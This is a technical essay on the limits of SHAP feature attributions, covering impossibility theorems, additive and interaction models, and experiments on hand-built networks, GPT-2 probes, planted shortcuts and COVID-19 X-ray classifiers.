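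Many users also average the absolute SHAP values over a dataset to rank features by overall importance. Until recently, there was no method for putting a confidence interval around this average. Whitehouse and colleagues provide one, along with a version for squared SHAP values. The usual procedure fits a model, computes its SHAP values and takes the mean. They show that errors in the fitted model bias this estimate, and that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the model's error shrinks faster than 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. Flexible models don't learn that fast, so Whitehouse and colleagues add terms to their estimators that correct for errors in the fitted model and in the SHAP values. The absolute value function also has a corner at zero, so they replace it with a smooth curve.

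These intervals concern the true relationship between the features and the outcome, which the fitted model is only used to estimate. A narrow interval can show, for instance, that a feature is important for predicting mortality in a population, but not how a particular model reached its prediction for one patient. The method also requires that any combination made by mixing features from two examples must be one that could occur in the data. The copied feature violates this condition, since taking x1 from one example and x2 from another gives unequal values half the time.

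## Proofs about what can be inferred about a model from its attributions

Once we know the model and the value function, the axioms determine the attribution. SHAP users usually want to reason in the other direction, using the attribution to learn something about a model they can't read. Different models can have the same attribution, so this inference can fail even when the Shapley values are exact.

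The lender's model f = 10·x1 + 10·x1·x2 gives the applicant with a job and savings the attribution (15, 5). Suppose a second lender uses g = 15·x1 + 5·x2. Both models return 20 for this applicant and 0 at the baseline. The attribution for g is also (15, 5), because each feature adds the same amount whichever feature is added first. But if the applicant loses her job, f falls to 0 and g falls only to 5.

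Suppose she uses a rule to decide, from the attribution alone, whether she would keep any points after losing her job. The rule's input is the same two numbers for both lenders, so it gives the answer yes with the same probability p for each. It is therefore right about g with probability p and about f with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 for any rule, as they would if she had never seen the attribution.

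This pair of toy models illustrates the problem but doesn't prove that attributions are uninformative in general. For example, losing the job lowers the score under both, so a rule that predicted a lower score would be right for both models.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result. It treats an inference from attributions as a hypothesis test. The user starts with a claim about how the model behaves near an input, such as "a slightly higher income would raise the score". A test is any rule that takes the attributions and returns yes or no, possibly with some randomness. Its sensitivity is the probability of a yes when the claim is true, and its specificity is the probability of a no when the claim is false. Both depend on the model, so the paper takes the lowest value of each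 over all the models under consideration.

They prove that sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1 for every such test. Guessing also reaches this limit. For example, someone who ignores the attribution and answers yes 70 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

The theorems apply to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness, which is the efficiency axiom applied to models, means that the attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its attribution is the same weighted sum of theirs. Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions. The proofs do not cover conditional SHAP.

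Bilodeau and colleagues also assume that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the claim is about, and that the class of possible models contains piecewise linear functions, whose graphs in one variable are straight segments joined end to end. Ordinary neural networks easily meet the second assumption, since many of them compute such functions.

Under these assumptions, one can choose a model's behaviour near the input independently of its attribution. For example, a model f might have a single feature with input 1 and baseline 0, and the claim might be about how f behaves between 0.9 and 1.1. The attribution is then f(1) − f(0), by completeness. Each function in the table is linear between the listed points.

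| Behaviour near the input | f(0) | f(0.9) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Falling | 0 | 5.1 | 5 | 4.9 | 5 |
| Flat | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rising steeply | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An attribution of 5 is compatible with a function that rises, falls or stays flat around the input. The steepest function has an attribution of zero. Each function takes whatever values between 0 and 0.9 are needed to produce the chosen attribution, and the claim doesn't cover that interval. If the baseline is a distribution, the attribution is f(1) minus the average output over the baseline distribution, and changing the function at baseline values outside the neighbourhood can shift that average.

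For several features, the model can be a sum of one such function per feature. Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both linear, so we can attribute each function separately, and neither method credits a feature for a function it doesn't appear in. Each feature's attribution therefore depends only on its own function. For any list of attributions, then, the claim is true of one model with that list and false of another. A test can't tell the two models apart from their attributions, so the argument about the two lenders applies.

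The assumptions about the baseline and the model class are both essential. If the baseline were 0.95 instead of 0, the rising function would have an attribution of 0.05 and the falling one −0.05, so we could tell the direction from the sign. If we knew that the function was a straight line, an attribution of 5 over a distance of 1 would mean a slope of 5 everywhere.

### What a sign or a zero shows

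Bilodeau and colleagues highlight two common inferences that the theorems rule out. The first is that a positive attribution means raising the feature would raise the output. People rely on this when they use attributions for recourse, which means advising someone how to change a decision. The second is that a zero attribution means the output is insensitive to the feature. People rely on this when they check whether a model uses a spurious feature. In the table, the falling function is a counterexample to the first inference, and the steep function is a counterexample to the second.

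The sign of an attribution can mislead even in a linear model. Let f = 3·x, where x averages 0. At x = −1 the attribution is −3 because this value of x puts the output below average, but raising x would still raise the output because the coefficient, 3, is positive.

In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) turn the inference about signs into a formal requirement. They call an attribution method locally qualitatively faithful if, in some region around the input, the output rises with every feature that has a positive score and falls with every feature that has a negative one. They prove that, for differentiable classifiers on continuous data, every such method is qualitatively equivalent to taking the gradient. They also report that SHAP can give unfaithful explanations of logistic regression, where the true direction of each feature's effect is known.

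The gradient indicates only how small changes to a feature affect the output. Potyka and colleagues give the example of a classifier that flags feature values far from zero. At −0.5 its output is about 0.56. Raising the feature to 0 lowers the output to 0.50, but raising it to 1 increases the output to about 0.73. No single sign describes both effects, so a question about the direction of the effect also has to specify the size of the change.

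Checking many inputs can reveal that a feature with a SHAP value of zero at one input still affects the output. The steep function in the table, for example, has an attribution of 0 at the input 1 but −1 at 0.9. Practitioners often discard features whose average absolute SHAP value over a dataset is close to zero. But *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a feature can have a marginal SHAP value of zero at every input in the data even though the output depends on it. Its example uses data on a ring and a function found with a linear program.

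We can check a smaller case by hand. Let x1 and x2 be whole numbers from 1 to 4, and suppose that only the eight combinations in bold occur, all equally often.

| | x2 = 1 | x2 = 2 | x2 = 3 | x2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | **1** | **1** | −3 | −3 |
| x1 = 2 | 3 | **−1** | **−1** | 3 |
| x1 = 3 | −3 | −3 | **1** | **1** |
| x1 = 4 | **−1** | 3 | 3 | **−1** |

In the data, the output is 1 when x1 is odd and −1 when x1 is even, and x2 alone does not help predict it. For the input (1,1), the average output before any feature is known is 0. If x1 becomes known first, marginal SHAP averages the whole top row, including the two combinations that never occur, and the average falls to −1. If x2 is already known, the average is 0 (the mean of the first column), and adding x1 raises it to 1. The Shapley value of x1 is the average of −1 and 1, which is 0. The same cancellation happens at all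 eight inputs in the data, and x2 receives the entire output.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues fix the procedure by also computing SHAP values at inputs that never occur. They define the extended support as every combination of the values that the features take individually, here all 16 cells. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero throughout the extended support if and only if the model's output there does not depend on the feature. In the table, x1 has a SHAP value of −2 at (1,3), which reveals its influence. In practice, one shuffles each column of the dataset independently before running KernelSHAP.

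They also prove a bound for averages that are small but not zero, since real averages are rarely exactly zero. Suppose the model has d features and an output between 0 and 1, and that a feature's average absolute SHAP value on the shuffled distribution is at most ε. Then some function that ignores the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below d²·ε. This guarantee is weak unless ε is tiny. Always predicting 0.5 also ignores the feature and has an error of at most 0.25, so with ten features the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.0025.

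The bound also averages the error over shuffled data, and real inputs may be a small part of that data. For example, if ten yes-or-no features are exact copies of each other, shuffling spreads the data over 1,024 combinations, only two of which occur in the real data. The two functions could differ greatly on both of those combinations and still have a small average error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer the shuffling step to people who already use SHAP to discard features, but do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for this.

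### Whether the theorems matter for trained models

The impossibility theorems are worst-case results. They show that some models have misleading attributions, but a defender of SHAP can reply that training rarely produces such models. How often attributions mislead depends on the shape of the learned functions.

The sign would often be wrong if functions were drawn at random. Suppose the baseline is below the input and the function between them consists of three segments of equal length. Each segment is equally likely to rise or fall, and always at the same rate. The attribution is positive if most segments rise, while the slope just before the input depends only on the last segment. The two disagree in sign when the first two segments both go the opposite way from the last, which happens 25 per cent of the time. With five segments the figure is 31 per cent, and it approaches 50 per cent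 as the number of segments grows.

In this calculation, the reliability of the sign depends on how often the function changes direction between the baseline and the input. If it never does, the sign is always right, so users can correctly interpret the sign for income in a model whose output rises steadily with income. Trained models aren't functions drawn at random, so an average over hypothetical models can't replace measurements on trained ones.

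Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions on trained neural networks and reported the results as ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the attribution threshold for answering yes varies. Guessing gives a diagonal line, and the curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to it. Nobody had designed these networks to mislead, so the problem is not confined to artificial functions. The results depend on the task and the size of the neighbourhood, so one cannot use them as a failure rate for another model.

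### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know and then run the model to find out. The applicant who wonders what would happen if she lost her job needs only one run, on the input (0,1), where f returns 0 and g returns 5. To check a claim about a whole neighbourhood, the user can run the model on random inputs from that neighbourhood and see how often the claim holds.

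The number of runs needed depends on how rare the exceptions are. If the claim fails for 1 per cent of the neighbourhood, 230 random inputs will find an exception with a probability of about 90 per cent. If it fails for one input in 10,000, reaching the same probability takes about 23,000 inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that, once the task is defined, repeated runs of the model can outperform complex attribution methods. Even 23,000 runs is few compared with exact marginal SHAP, which would take more than 100 million for an arbitrary model with 20 features and 100 baseline examples.

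Direct querying requires the user to specify which features may change and by how much, and the answer applies only to those changes. Randomly changing one feature at a time can also produce off-distribution inputs, as marginal SHAP does. But the user can see which inputs were used and exclude the unrealistic ones, whereas a SHAP value combines the model's outputs for realistic and unrealistic inputs into one number.

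### Additive models

SHAP does recover one large class of models. A generalized additive model has the form f = c + f1(x1) + … + fd(xd), where c is a constant and each fi can be any curve in one feature. The second lender's g is an example, and f is not, because of its joint bonus. Under marginal SHAP, each attribution in such a model equals the feature's centred contribution:

φi = fi(xi) − E[fi(Xi)],

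where the last term is the average of fi over the data.

In the proof, feature i's term in the sum has its average value when the feature is unknown and changes to fi(xi) when it becomes known. No other term changes, so the feature's marginal contribution is the same in every coalition and equals its average over coalitions. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, point out that this holds however strongly the features depend on each other. Conditional SHAP needs independent features for the same result, because otherwise learning one feature also shifts the expected values of other terms.

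They checked this by training an additive model on a travel dataset, running standard KernelSHAP software on it, and plotting one feature's attributions against its values. The points lay almost exactly on the curve the model had learned for that feature. So for an additive model, a user who collects attributions at enough inputs can draw each feature's curve, up to a constant, and read from it how any change in the feature would affect the model's output.

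This is consistent with the impossibility theorems, although the functions in the proof sketched above are themselves additive. A single attribution gives the height of the curve at one point, but a test of local behaviour needs its slope. Bordt and von Luxburg also stress that Shapley values don't describe the function near the input.

If the model is additive, comparing attributions at two inputs supplies the missing information. Under g, the job's attribution is 15 at (1,1) and 0 at (0,1), and losing the job lowers the score by 15. Under f, the job's attributions are the same, but losing the job lowers the score by 20. Users therefore need to know whether the model contains interactions before relying on such comparisons.

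### Interaction values

Bordt and von Luxburg show that one can write any model as a sum of terms, one for each feature, pair of features, group of three, and so on. The value function determines these terms. A feature's Shapley value is its own term plus an equal share of every joint term it belongs to. A feature that takes part in several interactions can therefore receive a value of zero if the interaction terms have different signs.

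Shapley interaction values give each pair's interaction effect separately instead of dividing it among the features. For two features with a single baseline, the interaction is v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅). For f this is 20 − 10 − 0 + 0 = 10, and for g it is 20 − 15 − 5 + 0 = 0.

| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (job, savings) | 15, 5 | 15, 5 |
| Job on its own | 10 | 15 |
| Savings on their own | 0 | 5 |
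| Job and savings together | 10 | 0 |

With the interaction listed separately, the applicant can see that her savings add no points under f unless she also has a job. She can also work out that she would lose 10 + 10 = 20 points if she lost the job, which the Shapley values alone do not show.

Bordt and von Luxburg extend the same idea to groups of up to n features and call the results n-Shapley values. These values recover any additive model whose terms each involve at most n features, and when n equals the number of features, they describe every term of any model. But the explanation grows quickly with n. For a model with 20 features, it contains 210 numbers if we stop at pairs and more than a million if we include every group.

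Larger interactions are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, which consist of a single interaction among k features. With enough samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction but could not measure it precisely with a reasonable number of samples. With too few samples, the estimates contained spurious effects for smaller groups of features, which a user might mistake for simple effects in the model.

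Many models for tabular data contain few interactions or do not need them. On four tabular datasets, Bordt and von Luxburg found that additive models without interactions were fairly accurate compared with boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. On the more complex datasets, some model with interactions was usually slightly better. The nearest-neighbour classifier was often less accurate than the additive model and had very high levels of interaction, but it is easy to explain by showing the training examples closest to the input. A model with many interactions is hard to summarise feature by feature, but it can still be easy to understand.

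The impossibility argument also applies to interaction values at a single input. The rising and falling functions in the earlier table involve only one feature, so they have no interactions, and the two functions have the same interaction values as well as the same Shapley values.

### A later response

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, object that Bilodeau and colleagues test for model behaviour in a neighbourhood, while a SHAP value describes a single point. They regard interactions as SHAP's real limitation. Their objection fairly defends what SHAP computes, but it also implies that users shouldn't use an attribution to infer how the model responds to local changes, which is the practice the theorems address.

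Enouen and Liu treat each feature's conditional SHAP attribution as a function over all inputs. They prove that conditional SHAP succeeds on every hypothesis about a class of models if and only if the class has no interactions. They count two kinds of interaction: synergy, where features have a joint effect, as in the lender's bonus, and redundancy, where features carry the same information. Conditional SHAP mixes the two because it divides both among the features involved.

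They derive a practical check from this result, which is to train an additive model on the same data. If it matches the original model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, SHAP can generally be trusted on that dataset. If not, the user should be wary. In their experiment on classifying bird photographs, the additive model fell far short. By this standard, SHAP saliency maps for image classifiers have much weaker support than SHAP values for many tabular models.

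Failing the check is a good reason for caution, but passing it proves less than Enouen and Liu suggest. Suppose f = x1 and x2 is a copy of x1. This model is additive, so an additive model would match it perfectly, yet conditional SHAP gives half the credit to x2, which f does not use. This is consistent with their theorems, under which conditional SHAP fails on some additive models when features are correlated.

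For a user of marginal SHAP, matching accuracy is also weak evidence about the original model. If every applicant in the data has either both a job and savings or neither, g reproduces all of f's scores, although f contains an interaction and g does not. The user would learn that an additive model can reproduce the lender's scores on these applicants, but could not conclude that the lender uses one. Correlated features also limit rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

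## Experiments in which the right answer is known or can be checked by intervention

The proofs show that attributions can mislead, but not whether they do so for a particular network. To find out, an experimenter needs a way to learn which features the network uses that doesn't rely on the attribution. Some researchers set the network's weights by hand, so they know how it works before they run any attribution method. Others train a network on data that contain an artificial shortcut and verify that it has learned the shortcut. Researchers can also intervene on a trained network by changing its input or internal activations and measuring the effect on its output.

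For the applicant with a job and savings, removing a feature changed the score by a different amount from its Shapley value. The two measures can also disagree about which feature matters most. Suppose another lender gives 10 points to applicants who have savings or a guarantor, nothing extra for having both, and 4 points for a steady job. For an applicant with all three, compared with a baseline of none, the Shapley values are 5 for the savings, 5 for the guarantor and 4 for the job. Removing only the savings or only the guarantor doesn't change the score, because the other still earns the 10 points. Removing only the job lowers the score by 4 points. SHAP therefore ranks the job last, while single removals rank it first, though both calculations are correct. When attributions and interventions disagree, some of the disagreement may come from features that can substitute for each other in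 this way.

### A network with hand-set weights

A network trained on a dataset with a known rule may learn a different rule that works equally well, so the correct attribution is not guaranteed to be known. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a network trained on two images. One shows a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other shows a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly. It was still right every time when shown only the edge objects, but did no better than guessing when shown only the central ones. An experimenter who assumed that the network used both objects would have marked down an attribution for correctly ignoring the centre.

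Their solution is to write the network as well as the data. Its main task is to name the most common colour in an image that contains four patches of different colours on a dark grey background. They build it from ordinary network parts, chiefly the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The first component tests whether a whole number x is greater than i:

I>i(x) = ReLU( ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1) ).

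For i = 4 and x = 6 this gives ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, and for x = 4 it gives 0. Subtracting the test for "greater than 5" from the test for "greater than 4" produces a detector that returns 1 only for 5. A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers, for red, green and blue, so three such detectors can recognise a colour. The network adds their outputs, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU, which leaves 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the pixels of each colour, and a final softmax converts the four counts into probabilities.

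The design determines the correct attribution for each pixel. Each pixel of the winning colour counts as +1 towards that colour's probability, each pixel of the other three colours counts as −1 because it adds to a competing total, and each background pixel counts as 0. Zhang and colleagues also add channels that respond to any colour the network was not built for by randomly disturbing the counts. This imitates the unpredictable outputs of trained networks on off-distribution inputs.

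Zhang and colleagues score each attribution by its precision, which is the share of the total attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and its recall, which measures how fully it covers them. A method passes if the combined score is at least 0.5. DeepSHAP passed when the test ignored the sign of the attributions. It failed both when positive attributions were compared with the +1 pixels and when negative attributions were compared with the −1 pixels, because it often gave relevant pixels the wrong sign.

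Exact Shapley values would not contain this error if the grey background were the baseline and each pixel were one player. Adding a pixel of the winning colour raises that colour's probability whichever pixels are already present, and adding a pixel of another colour lowers it. A pixel's Shapley value is the average of these changes over all orders of adding the pixels, so it must have the same sign. The errors therefore come from DeepSHAP's approximation, the choice of baseline, or both.

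The choice of baseline is a plausible cause of DeepSHAP's failure. Zhang and colleagues ran it with a black baseline, coded (0,0,0), while the background is (20,20,20). People can barely see the difference, but this network processes black as an unfamiliar colour, which activates its extra channels. Integrated Gradients failed the test with the black baseline and passed with the grey one. They list only the black baseline for DeepSHAP, so the experiment can't show whether the baseline or the method caused the failure. In a second network, which counts white pixels on a black background and returns the remainder after division by 30, black is the correct baseline. DeepSHAP was close to perfect on nearly all images there, but the answer key has no negative pixels, so this test can't reveal sign errors.

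The finding still matters in ordinary use because black is a common default baseline and nobody can look up the correct baseline for a trained network. It is a reason to distrust the red and blue of a DeepSHAP heatmap more than its outline. It is much weaker evidence about KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP, which don't use DeepSHAP's approximation.

### SHAP on the internal features of a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, intervened on GPT-2 Small, a trained language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The players in their game were features from a sparse autoencoder rather than words. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of features from a large set, with only a few active at a time. Researchers use these features because many seem to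 correspond to a recognisable concept.

The inputs were single sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. For each sentence, Xie and Al-Moubayed took the activations after layer 7 at the last token (a word or part of a word) and expressed them as 32,768 features. They then trained two probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the sentiment from these features. The linear probe classified 76.1 per cent of sentences correctly. The other probe, a small neural network, classified 73.5 per cent correctly using only 116 features, selected because they had nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5 per cent of sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed used SHAP to explain each probe's output, calculating the values exactly for the linear probe and using DeepSHAP for the neural network.

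They measured the effects in GPT-2 itself by either ablating a feature (setting it to zero) or steering it (adding a chosen amount to it). After each change, they converted the features back into activations, ran the remaining layers, and recorded how far the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word had shifted. To exclude errors introduced by the autoencoder, they compared each result with a run that passed through the autoencoder with the features unchanged.

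The main comparison steers each of the 116 features in turn and uses rank correlations, which are 1 if two lists have the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. The importance correlation compares the sizes of the attributions with the sizes of the effects, and the directional correlation also accounts for their signs.

| | Linear probe | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, importance | 0.256 | 0.279 |
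| SHAP, direction | −0.054 | −0.157 |
| Raw probe weights, direction | 0.410 | not applicable |

Both importance correlations were weak, though statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Squaring them suggests that the two rankings share about 7 or 8 per cent of their variation. Neither directional correlation for SHAP was significant.

Xie and Al-Moubayed's averaging of the attributions explains much of the directional result for the linear probe. As in the linear loan model, a feature's SHAP value is w·(x − μ), where w is its weight, x its activation and μ its average activation over 100 background sentences. They averaged these values over 2,000 other sentences before comparing them with the effects. The averaged SHAP value is therefore w multiplied by the difference between the feature's average in the 2,000 sentences and its average in the 100. Both groups are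 random samples of the same reviews, so this difference is mostly sampling error. For example, a feature with a weight of 2 and averages of 0.50 in the 2,000 sentences and 0.52 in the background sentences gets an averaged SHAP value of −0.04, although it always pushes the probe towards "positive". A different background sample could reverse the sign. The raw weights don't have this problem, which fits their much higher correlation.

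Attributions for individual sentences are a fairer test of direction. In each of 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated the features with the largest SHAP values for that sentence and those with the largest average values. They then restricted the comparison to active features, because ablating an inactive one changes nothing. The directional correlations were 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the small network, compared with −0.311 and −0.438 for the averaged values. They conclude that averaging destroys information about direction, which the formula above also implies for the linear probe. But the per-sentence correlations are small, and improving on a nearly random sign shows little.

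Individual attributions had no such advantage for importance. Among active features, their correlation was 0.202 for the linear probe and 0.077 for the small network, compared with 0.285 and 0.371 for the averaged values. The averages would have identified which active features mattered most in a given sentence at least as well as the SHAP values computed for that sentence.

### Agreement between attribution methods

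Users sometimes run several attribution methods and treat agreement as evidence that the answer is right. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this on the small network with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input, which multiplies the slope at the input by the feature's distance from the baseline. The correlation between rankings was 0.804 for Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input, 0.617 for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and 0.418 for SHAP and Gradient×Input. None of the three methods had a correlation above 0.279 with the measured importance of the features.

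For the linear probe, all three methods reduce to the same formula and so agree perfectly, yet their shared ranking has a correlation of only 0.256 with the effects in GPT-2. Methods can agree because their formulas are similar or because they all describe the probe accurately, and neither reason requires GPT-2 to depend on the same features. Agreement between the maps of different models is a separate matter because it involves more than one set of weights.

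### Inserted and deleted sentiment

A low correlation could mean that SHAP is unfaithful or that the experiment is too insensitive to detect faithfulness. To tell these apart, Xie and Al-Moubayed made pairs of sentences that differ in a known way. In one set, they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. In the other, they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They then checked whether attributions were higher for the features whose activation had changed than for randomly chosen other features.

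Xie and Al-Moubayed report the result as an AUROC, the probability that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. SHAP reached 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction for 70 per cent of insertions and 77 per cent of deletions, so the measurement did register most of the deletions. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, and that attributions detect the presence of an influence better than its absence.

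The two kinds of edit differ in other ways that could produce the same gap. The inserted clause always comes at the end of the sentence, next to the last token, where the features are read, while a deleted word can be anywhere. The insertion also adds words that carry no sentiment, which can also change features. The averaged SHAP values, which are the same for every sentence, scored 0.792 on insertions, as did the attributions computed for each edited sentence, so that score doesn't show that SHAP identified the features particular to each edit.

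### How much the language-model study can support

The significant importance correlations depend on some experimental choices. When Xie and Al-Moubayed steered features at every token rather than only the last, the correlation for the small network fell to 0.210 and was no longer significant. They also repeated the analysis on ten random draws of 20 features, and none of the 150 tests was significant after correction. This is expected because, with 20 features, a correlation must be about 0.45 to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold even before correction. The average importance correlations over those draws, 0.264 and 0.189, were not far from the main results.

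The study covers one small model, one autoencoder, one layer and one task. It also computes attributions for a probe but measures effects in the language model. The probe may use a feature that correlates with sentiment in film reviews but that GPT-2's later layers don't use, in which case a correct attribution for the probe would fail the test. The linear probe's SHAP values are exact, so errors in computing them can't explain its weak correlation. The experiment is better evidence against using SHAP on a probe to learn what a language model relies on than against SHAP's account of the probe.

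### Planted shortcuts

In earlier experiments, researchers planted a shortcut in the training data of image classifiers. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When shown backgrounds with no animal in them, the network chose the matching animal 97 per cent of the time, which confirmed that it had learned to use the backgrounds.

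Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of 15 attribution methods, including KernelSHAP, with two reference maps. The first assigns all the credit to the background. The second weights the first by the method's own attribution for the background without the animal. They measured how alike the maps looked using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. KernelSHAP scored 0.58 against the first reference map and 0.78 against the second. Both scores are far above the score for random maps, and the researchers conclude that the methods can detect a shortcut of this kind.

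KernelSHAP's 0.78 was the lowest of the 15 scores on the second key, but it was also the least precise, and the next-lowest method scored 0.80. The ranking of methods depends heavily on the key. VarGrad, which is based on how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored 0.075 on the first key, almost the lowest, and 0.98 on the second, the highest. The first key is also open to dispute. The 97 per cent shows that the background was sufficient for a correct answer, but the network might still have given some weight to the animal, and a method that reported this would then score worse on that key.

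In the same study, Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10 per cent of the training examples, a fault that is not visible in the images. They then compared the maps for a mislabelled image with the maps from a network trained with its correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps were of little use for detecting wrong labels.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when users, unlike the researchers in the background experiment, don't know where to look. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in images of one class. To measure each network's reliance on the signal directly, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes and counted how many moved to the planted class. They classed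 a network as relying on the signal if more than 85 per cent of the images moved, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did.

They tested four gradient-based attribution methods, but not SHAP. Integrated Gradients is the closest of the four to SHAP. The table gives the similarity between its attribution maps for tagged images and an answer key that credits only the tag.

| Task | Network relies on the tag | Normal network |
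|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The maps pointed to the tag when the network relied on it, but for dog breeds they pointed to it almost as strongly when the network did not. Adebayo and colleagues call these false alarms. The label may be slightly too harsh, because a normal network is one whose predicted class rarely changes when the tag appears, and its output could still depend on the tag to a smaller degree. But a map that looks nearly the same in both cases does little to help a user tell whether the tag drives the decision.

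When the user saw only images without the tag, the maps did not reliably reveal the shortcut. SHAP might do better in principle. Suppose a network returns 1 for images with the tag and 0 for the rest, and a fifth of the background images have the tag. For an image without the tag, marginal SHAP then assigns −0.2 to the corner where the tag would have been, because the network's average output is 0.2. The user would still have to work out why an empty corner matters.

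All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. A heatmap can show which part of an image the network relied on but not which property of that part it used, so even a perfect map of the background wouldn't distinguish a network that responds to blur from one that responds to grass.

Other researchers obtained similarly mixed results. Adebayo and colleagues describe two such experiments. In the first, by Zhou and colleagues (2021), attributions also failed on shortcuts that people can't easily see. In the second, by Bastings and colleagues (2021), which used text, success depended on the task and the kind of shortcut. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) rebuilt the 2020 design to check a new set of faithfulness tests. A smoothed and squared variant of Integrated Gradients did better than the ordinary version on both the new tests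 and the similarity scores.

### A shortcut in COVID-19 X-ray classifiers

Shortcuts can also arise without being planted, as they did in medical research early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Several groups had reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and investigated what the networks had learned.

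The training data made shortcuts easy to learn. The 408 positive X-rays came from a collection drawn from scientific publications and websites, while all 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In an account by the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021), Janizek explained that a system trained on such data can learn to recognise datasets instead of the disease.

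The first sign of a problem was a drop in the networks' accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.76 on X-rays from a Spanish hospital system. Chance is 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their apparent skill. The gap remained when the researchers used simpler networks, and when they counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

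Saliency maps suggested what the networks might be using. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, and the small letters marking a patient's left or right side, none of which radiologists normally use to look for COVID-19. The style of the letters differed between the sources.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested the letters by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. In the positive image, the log-odds of COVID-19 fell from 10.00 to 4.37, so the odds fell by a factor of almost 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. The predicted probability of COVID-19 was still about 99 per cent, so the letters had a strong influence but were not the network's only evidence. In another test, moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19,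 which suggests that the networks also used differences in how patients were positioned.

In a further check that did not use saliency maps, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative networks to convert negative X-rays into images that resembled positive ones, and the reverse. These networks often added or removed the letters and changed the image borders, and the classifiers usually assigned the converted images to the new class. The networks also changed how opaque the lungs appeared, which is a real sign of the disease, so the classifiers had genuine evidence available as well as shortcuts.

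The maps were useful here as a source of hypotheses, but the case against the classifiers would stand without them because it rests on the swaps, the moved shoulders and the Spanish data. If those experiments had not been done, a bright patch over a letter could have been a false alarm of the kind that Adebayo and colleagues found in normal networks. One confirmed case also gives no success rate, since nobody has a complete list of what these classifiers used and which parts of it the maps missed.

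### The gap between constructed and trained models

Hand-built networks supply the complete list only because they are unusually orderly. In Zhang and colleagues' colour counter, each colour has its own channel and each pixel counts equally. Training doesn't impose such an arrangement, so a trained network may spread one piece of information over many units, or use a pattern that no experimenter would think to put in an answer key. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, although it has ordinary layers, and that they did not study transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

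An answer key can also depend on a convention. The colour counter's key assigns −1 to every pixel of a losing colour. But if the winning colour leads each rival by 20 pixels, its probability is above 0.99999, and removing one losing pixel hardly changes it. The key is a reasonable description of the counting, but it poorly predicts the effect of a small edit. Any key for the first lender's model would need a convention for sharing the joint bonus. Experimenters naturally choose models whose answer nobody would dispute, so their tests reveal least about interactions, where many of SHAP's proven problems lie.

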